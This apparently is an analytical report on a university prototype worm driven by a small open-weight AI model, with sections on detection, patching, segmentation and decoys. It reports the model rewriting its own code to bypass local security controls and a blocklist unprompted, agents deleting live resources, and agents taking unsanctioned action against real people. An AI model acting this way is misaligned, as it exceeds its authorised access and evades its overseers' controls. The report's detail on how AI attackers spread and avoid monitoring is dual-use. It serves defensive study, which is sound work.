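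Agee told Live Science that the experiment was at best a proof of concept in a "target-rich test environment". Agee thinks it shows that the approach is possible, but not that it would work reliably in even a minimally defended company. Hutchins objects to the phrase "almost any device" for a similar reason, since a device can be a possible target even if the worm is unlikely to infect it.

O'Reilly told Goldman that monitoring, authentication barriers and "operational friction" could dramatically change the outcome. Horwitz told TechTarget that the inconsistent configurations and old systems in real networks make it harder for a worm to spread. In the same article, Wilkes argued that this disorder gives attackers openings, since large companies tend to have forgotten devices and exceptions to their own rules. Inconsistent configurations are a bigger obstacle to a worm that repeats one exploit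 than to one that works out a new attack for each host. The sceptics' case is stronger on monitoring and authentication, which FakeCorp's design did not test.

### Failed attempts and the risk of detection

Lahav told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can trigger security defences. In the Toronto data, malformed attack code caused 66% of the worm's failed exploitation attempts, through syntax mistakes, wrong settings or a failure to carry the output of one step into the next. In another 25%, the model identified the right type of weakness but could not find its exact location.

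The worm did best at local privilege escalation, which means gaining administrator rights on a machine where it already had ordinary access, and succeeded 72% of the time. Its success rates for web applications, Windows privilege escalation and attacks using passwords were between 34% and 49%. Companies have many Windows machines and web applications, so the worm's success rate in a real network might be lower than its average in testing.

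A failed attempt in FakeCorp only delayed the worm. In a monitored network, it would also give defenders a chance to notice the attack. Agee mentioned network scanning, repeated exploitation attempts and privilege escalation, and said that even basic monitoring could flag some of this behaviour.

The worm exploited 23.1 hosts per run at a success rate of 44%, so it made about 52 attempts. If defenders have the same chance, *p*, of noticing each attempt, and stop the whole worm as soon as they notice one, the chance that it gets through the week unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^52.

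| Chance that defenders notice an attempt | Chance that the worm goes unnoticed all week | Average hosts exploited before defenders notice or the week ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 18 |
| 5% | 7% | 8 |
| 20% | Under 0.01% | 2 |

With a 5% chance of catching the worm per attempt, defenders would stop it in 93% of cases, but by then it would have broken into about eight machines on average. The sceptics are therefore probably right that a monitored company would not lose most of its network this way. The breach could still be serious, since eight machines may be enough to steal or destroy a lot of data.

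The percentages in the table's left column are assumptions, and real attempts would not all be equally visible. The calculation also leaves out scanning, which would give defenders more chances. But stopping every copy at once would be hard, and Guan and colleagues designed the worm so that surviving copies keep going and can reinfect cleaned machines.

### Speed compared with WannaCry

According to Halstead and Righetti, an accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of FakeCorp, or roughly 3.3 hosts a day, so in seven hours it would have infected about one machine. If only a tenth of WannaCry's 300,000 infections came in its first seven hours, it was infecting over 4,000 machines an hour.

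The Toronto worm is slow because the model has to answer hundreds of queries for each target. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives defenders more time to respond than a conventional worm would.

The comparison with WannaCry is unfair in one way, because WannaCry could spread across the whole internet, while the Toronto worm had only 33 hosts. Outbreaks normally speed up at first because each new copy searches for more hosts to infect. In FakeCorp, the number of infected hosts grew at a roughly steady rate and then levelled off. The GPU pool may be the reason, because every new copy had to share the same computing power. If so, a worm that kept capturing GPUs could speed up as it spread. Alternatively, the hosts may have been hard to break into. The main runs can't distinguish between these explanations because they all used the same pool.

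### How the team answers the sceptics

Guan and colleagues left out concealment to make the prototype less useful to criminals. The worm does not encrypt its communications, delete traces or hide its use of a victim's computing power. They argue that the worm leaves obvious signs because of this choice, and that a future attacker could tell the model to clean up logs or imitate normal traffic. On a few occasions, the model rewrote the worm's code to bypass local security controls, although the team had not instructed it to improve itself.

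This answer works well for signs that an attacker could easily remove, such as connections on unusual network ports, but less well for the failed attempts, which come from the model's own mistakes. Hiding its activity would also give the model more to do, and most of its attacks already fail.

Stronger models have trouble being discreet too. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) has 14 test scenarios built from 11 real incidents in which AI agents found a genuine flaw but behaved carelessly. Some had put passwords in public uploads, and others had deleted live resources to prove they had access. No model both completed the task and stayed discreet more than 54% of the time. A panel of three language models judged the behaviour, and the scenarios came from situations where agents had already slipped up, so this figure is not the chance of evading a security team. The result still supports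 Lahav's description of AI systems as clumsy.

The team treats the failed attempts as limits of one small model and expects fewer as models get better at writing code. It also expects faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the five days. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in internal evaluations that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but it cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps, such as the one Mythos made. Many open-weight models are also too large for a single GPU, so a worm's model could lag further behind.

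Lahav also expects AI to keep improving, and O'Reilly called the research "an important warning sign". They disagree with the team more about how far the June result applies to real networks today than about where the technology is heading.

### Whether defence requires a "perfectly secure system"

Papernot went further than the preprint when he told the New York Times that defending against the worm takes "a perfectly secure system", which he said is not currently feasible. If he meant this literally, the experiment contradicts it. Each of the 33 hosts had a planted weakness and no protection, yet the worm failed to exploit an average of 9.9 of them in a week. It might have exploited some of those in a second week.

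The preprint's advice also depends on imperfect defences being useful. Guan and colleagues recommend finding and fixing weaknesses sooner, monitoring for the worm's behaviour, checking every access request and limiting which machines can reach each other. These measures don't make a network perfectly secure, but they reduce the number of machines a worm can take over and give defenders more time to stop it.

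Papernot's statement is easier to defend as a claim about guarantees. To be certain of never losing a machine, an organisation would need to have no reachable weakness anywhere, and no large organisation can promise that. He also told the newspaper that no single software fix protects a device from the worm, and the experiment supports this well. Vazdar's version is that an organisation can't solve the problem by patching because the worm finds another hole, but this is true only while there is another hole that the model can use.

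The team's web page has a similar problem of emphasis in its warning, quoted by Scientific American, that the world "is not prepared to face" the threat. That may be true of many organisations, but security teams already know the measures the team recommends.

### What the experiment can establish

In the main runs, a small open-weight model with the right harness found a weakness, broke in and started a working copy that could do the same. This continued for up to seven generations without human help. One clear success is enough to show that this is possible, so the lack of defences does not undermine the finding. Guan and colleagues include the theft of computing power in this core finding, although they tested installing the model on victims' GPUs separately.

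The experiment cannot provide a success rate for defended networks, and applying a fixed discount to the 70% would not produce one. The 15 runs show how much the worm's results vary on FakeCorp, where the number of infected hosts had a standard deviation of 3.2, but not how much they would vary between companies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites the worm as evidence that a model can plan attacks and spread across varied laboratory hosts, but does not assume that success probabilities carry over from one experiment to another.

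The same gap affects much of the research on AI attackers. AISI's simulated networks also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that assessments now probably need active defenders because the simpler tests have become too easy for AI. It also warned that tests with active defenders cost much more and that their results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

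### Tests against active defences

Some researchers had started running such tests before the preprint appeared. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended practice networks. After the researchers added AI defenders, the attackers' success rate fell to 0–55%. On a simulated company network, a defender running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised hosts by 45%, but did not keep the attacker out.

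*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up released six days after the Toronto preprint, reports 20 experiments on two networks with real monitoring software. The attacker always used Opus 4.6 and started with an entry point into the network. An AI defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and each session lasted about six hours in total. On the company network, the attacker won all ten experiments, compromising between 2 and 12 hosts. In eight of them, it took over the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to control the attack. On the military network, the defender won or reached a stalemate in all ten experiments.

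These results partly support both sides. An active defender with proper tools lost every time on the network most like an ordinary company's, which is bad news for anyone relying on monitoring alone. But the outcome depended entirely on the network, not on which model defended it. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade network completely, compared with 4 hours for a company network. The military network's layout may therefore have protected it as much as its defenders did. Several members of the team work for Alias Robotics, which supplied one of the two defending models.

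*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested an attacker that was already inside a Windows server against an AI defender at three strengths. The attacker succeeded 79% of the time overall, compared with 22% and 39% for two earlier systems, and succeeded less often as the defence got stronger. The 79% is probably too high for a real network. After each detection, the attacker learned what had given it away, which a real security team would not reveal. Even at its stronger settings, the AI defender had only four detection rules to help it.

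Realistic practice networks can be difficult for AI systems even without such a defender. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six frontier systems, and the best solved 16.1% of tasks that required breaking in through a website and 31.7% of those that started inside the network. Some systems altered their attack code to get past a host's defences, so endpoint protection will not always stop an attacker that can rewrite its tools.

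AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes tests of AI agents in an environment with the same defences as AISI's live research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step attack for under £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Agee's confidence in basic monitoring therefore looks too high, at least for cloud systems and frontier models. Lahav's point about strange behaviour holds up if the monitoring is good enough to detect it.

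AISI's staff also caught misbehaving agents outside a planned test of detection. On 28 July 2026, during a routine evaluation, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had already acted by the time monitoring revealed the problem.

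Most of the monitoring tools in the academic tests are free, so results against them may not apply to the products that large companies buy. Prinos and Brush point out in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) that leading commercial endpoint products now contain AI components that make their own decisions. They propose a way to evaluate AI agents that configure such products.

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a worm using a model that runs on a single GPU against active defences. The attackers in these later tests mostly used much stronger models, and several started with access that the Toronto worm had to gain. Guan and colleagues plan to release FakeCorp when their paper is formally published. Running the same worm there with endpoint detection and some hardened machines among the weak ones would be the most direct way to settle whether the result holds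 in a defended network.

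## Patching faster, and using AI to do it

Vazdar told Live Science that "you can't patch your way out of it". In the same article, Hutchins recommended installing patches promptly. McGraw's advice to Goldman was "Fix your damn software". Papernot had ruled out a single software fix, but in the University of Toronto announcement he still urged people to stop ignoring updates, because "every door you close is one less way in".

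These statements are compatible. A patch closes one of the worm's ways in but can't stop it if it has others, and how much the patch helps depends on how many are left.

### What one patch achieves

Suppose a machine has *n* weaknesses and the worm has a 70% chance of exploiting each one within a week, which matches the share of hosts it compromised in FakeCorp. If the chances are independent, the worm compromises the machine with probability 1 − 0.3^*n*. With three weaknesses, the risk is 97%. Fixing one lowers it to 91%, fixing a second lowers it to 70%, and fixing the last removes it. One more patch therefore does little for a badly neglected machine, which fits Vazdar's pessimism, but much more for a machine that is nearly up to date, which fits Papernot's advice.

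Some attacks need two flaws, one to get ordinary access to a machine and another to gain administrator rights. Patching either one blocks that route to full control. But Guan and colleagues point out that the worm can copy itself without administrator rights, so patching only the second flaw might not stop it from spreading.

Patches also don't fix general weaknesses such as default passwords and careless permissions, so a fully patched company could still be vulnerable to the worm. Averaged across hosts, the worm's attempts succeeded 55% of the time against these weaknesses, compared with 52% against catalogued software flaws.

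Because the worm's copies share passwords, it can break into a fully patched server if someone left that server's password on a neglected one. Hutchins and the university both recommend strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Hacker News adds that organisations should replace any password stored on a machine they suspect the worm has reached. If no patch exists for an old device, its owner can only limit what can connect to it.

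### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Much of the urgency in the reactions comes from the worm's success against flaws newer than its model. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on the three hosts with such flaws, though the results varied a lot between flaws.

| Flaw | What it lets an attacker do | Attempts that gained full control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marimo | Run commands without logging in | 13 of 27 | 48% |
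| Copy Fail (Linux) | Turn ordinary access into administrator rights | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Dirty Frag (Linux) | Turn ordinary access into administrator rights | 15 of 17 | 88% |

For the two Linux flaws, the worm could look up public exploit instructions in a document. Its 28 successes in 40 attempts show that it can follow a published method. They are weaker evidence that it could work out an attack from an advisory, which may give little more than the affected versions and the flaw's severity.

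Goldman wrote that the worm could read new advisories online in real time, but the test machines had no internet access, and the worm searched a knowledge base in its harness. Guan and colleagues say that such a worm could incorporate a new flaw within hours of its disclosure. CSO Online wrote that the prototype had shown this, but the experiment did not measure how long it takes.

But real attackers have been that fast. Marimo's flaw became public on 8 April 2026, and Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit it 9 hours and 41 minutes later, on a decoy machine. eSecurity Planet's *Marimo RCE Flaw Exploited Within Hours of Disclosure* quotes Sysdig's researchers as saying the attacker then stole credentials in under three minutes. No public exploit code existed at the time, according to Paganini (2026) in *CVE-2026-39987*, so the attacker did not have the kind of help the worm had with the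 Linux flaws.

A ten-hour deadline doesn't make sense for every patch, because attackers never use most flaws and Sysdig's observation concerned software that anyone on the internet could reach. The Hacker News recommends patching internet-facing machines first, and using other protections where a fix can't be installed by the next working day.

A worm like Toronto's would leave defenders more time to patch inside a network. If it started spreading at its FakeCorp pace on the day a flaw became public, and the company installed the fix everywhere on day three, about ten of the 33 machines would already be infected. The fix would remove one weakness from the other 23. Guan and colleagues advise organisations to compare a worm's pace with the time they need to test and install a patch.

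### Money, selection or speed

McGraw thinks organisations should spend more on fixing software. Goldman quotes McGraw praising the companies with access to Mythos for spending "literally millions of dollars finding and fixing bugs" and hoping others will follow. McGraw accepts that an organisation can spend too much on security, but thinks the right amount has gone up.

Herbert-Voss agrees that organisations patching "on human timelines" will fall behind. But since they can't fix everything, Herbert-Voss wants them to focus on the flaws that matter to an attacker.

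Evron, who sees time as the scarce resource, told CSO Online that until defensive AI matures, companies should give their staff coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) to bring them up to "machine speed", and then defend those agents too. The agents need defending because one with enough access to repair a company's systems could do great damage if an attacker took control of it. In the *Synthetic APTs* experiments, the attacker often used the defender's own management tool against it.

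Evron and Herbert-Voss, who put less weight on general spending, both have products to sell, while McGraw runs a non-profit institute. The three proposals also concern different parts of the same job, which involves finding a weakness, deciding whether it matters, and writing, testing and installing a fix.

AI has already made finding weaknesses cheap. At the median rental price, the Toronto worm's computing would have cost about $33 for each weakness it correctly identified. A defender could run the same sort of search, with the advantage of knowing what is on the network. Guan and colleagues recommend this, and suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch weaknesses. AISI's cloud test was an exercise of this kind.

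An AI search for weaknesses would often turn up familiar ones. Martin Reynolds of the software vendor Harness told TechTarget that AI gives attackers more speed and scale, often against the same flaws and misconfigurations that security teams have faced for years. Finding more of these will not help a company much if it has not had time to fix the ones it already knows about.

### Wider access to Mythos

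David Lie, the Toronto professor who reviewed the preprint, said in the New York Times article reprinted by The Star that "broader distribution" of Mythos "is the way to go", so that people can use it to fix vulnerabilities. He also told Scientific American that AI's uses in attack and defence are "mirrors of each other".

On 2 June, the date of the preprint, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access. It said the roughly 50 initial partners (slightly more than the New York Times had reported) had found over 10,000 serious flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new organisations were in 15 countries and worked in industries such as power, healthcare and communications.

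The expansion wasn't a response to the worm, though the Star's reprint makes it look like one by mentioning it directly after the researchers' call for it. Bloomberg published its story at 1 pm UTC, and the preprint came out that night.

Glasswing also addresses a different problem from the one the worm exposed, because its partners mainly search for zero-days. When a partner fixes a new flaw, its customers still have to install the update, and attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Customers whose software updates automatically are safer, but a mid-sized company that installs updates by hand has more work to do, and more known vulnerabilities if it falls behind.

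Lie's argument is stronger for organisations that can use a model to test their own networks, where it could also find weak passwords and bad settings. But patches have to be more reliable than attacks. The worm could still spread despite failing more than half the time, while a patch that failed that often, or broke the software it was meant to repair, would be useless.

Anthropic later shared some of the benefit without handing out the model. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which uses the company's strongest models to check participating projects for free. The same announcement reports that the models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*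 (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better still at finding flaws.

### Finding flaws outpaced fixing them

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

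| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of bugs patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) received about 21 reports and released about three fixes a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or mistakes and others describe bugs that maintainers have good reason not to fix.

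Press accounts gave a lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compared that with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Poireault described the 4,866 as almost 13% of the valid entries in Anthropic's public ledger, but they are 92%.

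*Glasswing*, a German analysis (Cornelißen, 2026), explains why the ledger lists 217 flaws as fixed and the dashboard lists 629. The dashboard counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. VulnCheck's research also suggests that 217 is too low, since it found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Still, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them, 4% by the ledger's count and 12% by the dashboard's.

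VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which is unfair because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement for its products. The public figures also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners found and fixed in their own products.

Organisations may well patch faster when they control the software, whereas an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

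Human checking is the slowest step before a report goes out. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 94% of them as real, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decline to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

That left maintainers to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's account, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor and nine were awaiting assessment. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt the 94% figure, but it also attributed the reports to OSS Scanner, whose findings have had no human review. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them suggests that human review filters out many false reports.

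Cornelißen's scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. The sample is tiny and self-reported, but it fits with the other evidence.

The extra money McGraw wants would therefore do more good paying for checking and repair than for more searching. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, likewise argues for sustained investment. Some companies have started this work, and Poireault (2026) describes one such effort in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

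### Choosing which flaws to fix

VulnCheck counted 93,450 catalogued flaws published in 2026 by 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400. An organisation that could pick those out would avoid nearly all of the patching work, which is a good argument for Herbert-Voss's approach.

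They are hard to pick out in advance. Severity ratings are little help when the tool that finds a flaw exaggerates them. According to figures Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. At the general rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the flaws were fixed before attackers took an interest, or that they were too new to have been exploited much.

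An adaptive worm might also make the 1.4% a worse guide. Writing an exploit takes effort, so attackers have reason to prefer flaws that give them many victims. A model that works out an attack for each host could use a flaw found on only a few machines. The Toronto experiment did not test this, because the team chose FakeCorp's weaknesses from standard lists of common threats. The main list of software flaws was a US government catalogue of those attackers already use. Fixing everything in that catalogue would have closed many of the worm's routes through FakeCorp, but not the ones that relied on passwords and bad settings.

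### The cost of hurrying

In November, Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time before it publishes the flaws it reports to them. Under its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), for flaws reported from January 2027, it will normally publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45 days. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so nobody can expect the bug to stay private for months. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, although some of those may be Anthropic's models finding the same bug twice.

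Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It plans to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and to agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

Owners will also have less time to patch. Anthropic will release full technical details of a flaw 30 days after a patch becomes available, down from 45. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Many machines would therefore still be vulnerable when the details appeared, and the Toronto worm had detailed instructions like these for the two Linux flaws. The shorter deadline makes sense only if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. Anthropic believes they would, but has not published a rate of rediscovery to support this.

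Installing patches in a hurry can also break things. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press (2026) linked the wider problem to organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. The evidence for that link is thin. The US director of national intelligence blamed patching for the agency's outage, but the government and the companies said the incidents were not connected, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

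Even one such failure gives a company reason to test a patch before installing it everywhere, but testing takes up the time that faster patching is supposed to save. Guan and colleagues want to automate the tests as well as the installation. A company could then patch faster without accepting more breakages, provided the automated tests catch the problems a person would have caught.

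## Containing and detecting the spread

Much of the advice to defenders was about limiting where a worm can go, because a machine's unpatched weaknesses, known or unknown, don't matter if the worm can't reach it. Matsuoka lists four measures that still break the worm's paths: segmentation, patching, isolating infected hosts and cancelling stolen credentials.

Horwitz told TechTarget that AI-powered threats don't make existing controls obsolete but "make weak execution more expensive".

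### Segmentation

Segmentation divides a network so that a compromised machine can reach only a few others. Microsegmentation does this for individual machines or applications. Guan and colleagues write on their web page that "even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach", but they did not test this, because every host in FakeCorp could reach every other. Forrester's analyst called microsegmentation essential. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* named segmentation as one of the research's two priorities for defenders, along with using AI to search their own networks for weaknesses.

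A rough calculation, which does not come from the preprint, shows how much reach matters:

R = c × v × s

R is the number of new infections that each infected host causes, c is the number of hosts it can reach, v is the share of those hosts with a weakness the worm can use, and s is the chance that a vulnerable host ends up with a copy of the worm. The outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Every FakeCorp host was vulnerable and 61.8% ended up with a copy, so s is about 0.62.

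| Hosts that each machine can reach | R if 10% are vulnerable | R if 30% are vulnerable | R if all are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

With one machine in ten vulnerable, the threshold is about 16 reachable hosts. A network just below the threshold is not very safe, because an outbreak with an R of 0.93 (rounded to 0.9 in the table) would still infect about 14 machines on average, including the first. An outbreak with an R of 0.3 would infect between one and two.

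*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses the same type of model for harm spreading between AI trading agents, and points out that only the product of the factors matters. On a company network, halving the number of machines an infected host can reach therefore limits the spread as much as halving the share that are vulnerable. A hospital or factory that cannot patch its old devices can limit connections to them instead.

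The calculation is greatly simplified. Its value of s is too high for one infected host acting alone, because it comes from many copies trying repeatedly for a week in an undefended network. Multiplying the success rates for a single attempt (44% for breaking in, 88% for copying) gives an s of about 0.39. With 32 reachable hosts, a tenth of them vulnerable, R would then be 1.2 instead of 2.0.

The formula also assumes that each infected host can reach a new set of uninfected machines. In a sealed network of 33 hosts with a tenth of them vulnerable, the worm would run out of targets after about three infections, whatever the value of R. Similarly, in a sealed segment of six machines, the worm can infect at most six, even if all of them are vulnerable.

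A few hosts can also do most of the spreading, which an average doesn't show. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studied a different kind of AI worm that passes between AI agents, found one agent that infected 19 others. The equivalent in a company is a server that manages all the other machines. Segmentation cannot cut that server off because it must be able to reach those machines to manage them.

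Companies also shouldn't rely on a firewall that runs on an infected machine, where the worm may have administrator rights. According to Help Net Security, the Toronto worm found a list of forbidden addresses in its own code and rewrote it without any prompting. The test network's outer controls still contained the worm because they ran in the software underneath the virtual machines.

### Zero trust and stolen passwords

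Under zero trust, the network checks every access request, even one from inside. Without such checks, a machine may accept a connection simply because it comes from the same office. Guan and colleagues recommend zero trust because the worm relies on moving from the first machine it infects to others, and Forrester and Help Net Security repeat the advice.

The checks do less against a worm that has a valid password and runs on an approved machine. They also fail if the attack works before login, as it did with the Marimo flaw. A separate gateway that checks users before they can reach the program would hide such a flaw from most infected hosts, though the gateway may have flaws of its own.

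CyberInsider and the University of Toronto both recommend multifactor authentication, which can stop the worm from logging in with a stolen password but not from exploiting a software flaw that bypasses the login. Machines also log in to each other using stored passwords and keys, with nobody present to approve the request, so multifactor authentication often doesn't cover the accounts that would help a worm most.

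During the experiments, the researchers accidentally packaged a configuration file containing management credentials with the worm's code. According to the preprint, as quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, the worm found the credentials and shared them among its copies, "causing a rapid increase in propagation". The calculation of R does not account for this effect because it treats each infection as a separate event.

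Stolen passwords can spread through a network faster than most organisations detect an intrusion, so The Hacker News recommends replacing them as soon as an intrusion is credibly suspected. Defenders would need to isolate the infected machine first, because a copy of the worm still running there could read the new password. They would also have to remove any access the worm had created for itself, since the prototype added its own login keys to machines, and these would keep working after a password change.

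### Separating the GPU machines

The Hacker News's first recommendation was to protect GPU machines. In a flat network, one compromised server with a GPU can do the reasoning for every infected device around it. Only 5 of FakeCorp's 33 hosts were designated GPU machines, so a similar company could protect most of the computing power the worm might steal by securing a small part of its network. An infected printer would then have nowhere inside the company to send its queries.

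Even if a company separates its GPU machines from the rest of its network, the worm could still use outside GPUs that the attacker rents. Separation would therefore work much better if the company also restricted outgoing connections, especially from printers and cameras, which rarely need to contact unfamiliar addresses.

Igor Lasic, a senior vice-president at ReversingLabs, is more concerned about machines that already host an AI model. He expects attackers to look for poorly protected ones and turn them into "on-site malware operators". He recommends isolating all such machines by default and allowing access only through tightly controlled gateways. This would make the models less convenient for staff, and most companies that run their own models do so because staff want to use them with internal data.

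### Signs of an AI-driven worm

Guan and colleagues saw three consistent patterns in the prototype's behaviour: connections on unusual network ports, login keys added to machines automatically, and the same credentials reused across hosts. The Hacker News also named unexpected AI inference on a machine as a sign. The movement of large model files, which O'Reilly mentioned to Goldman, would be another.

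Forrester's analyst thought a company would probably have detected the prototype easily, because it moved slowly and had no mature means of evasion. The analyst expected a more sophisticated worm to be much harder to spot.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious version could hide its activity, but some signs would be easier to hide than others. The unusual ports were a design choice, so an attacker could use others. Credential reuse is harder to give up because it is one of the main ways the worm gains access, although an attacker could make it less noticeable.

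The queries are the hardest to avoid, because an infected device without a GPU has to send hundreds of them to another machine for each target. An attacker could encrypt or disguise the traffic, but a security team may still notice that a camera has been exchanging data with an engineer's workstation for hours. If segmentation blocks the connection, the failed attempts could also be a warning.

The large model transfer that O'Reilly describes as a sign of the worm would appear less often than his comment suggests, because in the Toronto design only GPU hosts receive the model. Every other infected machine gets a much smaller program. A worm that took over a model already installed on a victim's machine, as Lasic fears, would avoid the large transfer.

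A GPU host that runs the model for its own attacks doesn't have to send queries to another machine. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) considers a similar problem, an employee who misuses a local model because it leaves no network traces, and looks for evidence on the machine itself. A company would have to monitor the GPU host directly and know whether it was supposed to be running a model. Forrester's analyst wants companies to keep an inventory of their AI agents and remove any they can't monitor. An inventory will become more important as staff install more AI tools, since without one an unexpected model will look like all the others.

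### Responding to an alert

Once defenders see a sign of the worm, they have to act before surviving copies reinfect cleaned machines. Nico Popp of the investment firm Crosspoint Capital Partners told ReversingLabs that companies will probably need AI agents to act quickly and involve a person only in extreme cases.

Automatic isolation caused two problems in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). Blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring software from sending alerts, so the AI defender could no longer monitor it. When the defender switched machines off, the simulated users switched them back on. Companies can avoid the first problem by leaving a protected route open for alerts. The second is harder to solve, because employees may not know that the defender turned off their computers on purpose.

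Evron told CSO Online that companies will soon need to measure how well they handle several breaches at once without disrupting daily work. Detection speed alone would not measure this, because a company that isolated half its computers within a minute would stop a worm but might also be unable to operate.

### Decoys and the tests of them

Forrester's analyst suggested deception technology as an extra layer of defence, which means planting fake machines, files or passwords that no legitimate user should need, so any use of them is a warning. Decoys can reveal the worm early and waste its computing power, but they do not block it by themselves.

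If a company added three decoy machines to a network of 33 real ones, a worm that could not tell them apart and attacked in random order would go after about eight real machines, on average, before it reached a decoy. At FakeCorp's 70% success rate, it would have broken into about six of them. With ten decoys, it would go after an average of three real machines first and break into about two. Scanning might reveal the worm sooner.

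By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of decoys against an AI-driven worm. The closest studies used AI agents that attack websites and other online services. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested small models running on local hardware against a mock service that leaked a real access key. In the first study, a 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored every decoy, found the leaked key and took the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session for each arrangement of decoys, so the result shows that an agent can skip decoys but not how often.

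A second study tried to separate the benefit of decoys from that of fixing the leak. It ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the service blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak fixed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak fixed and fake key planted there | 0 of 20 | 19 |

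Fixing the weakness prevented all the thefts. The fake key added a way to identify and block the attacker, which could be useful against a worm that would otherwise move on to the next machine. In a separate test, the system blocked one client about 0.3 seconds after a decoy raised an alert, while another client kept working normally.

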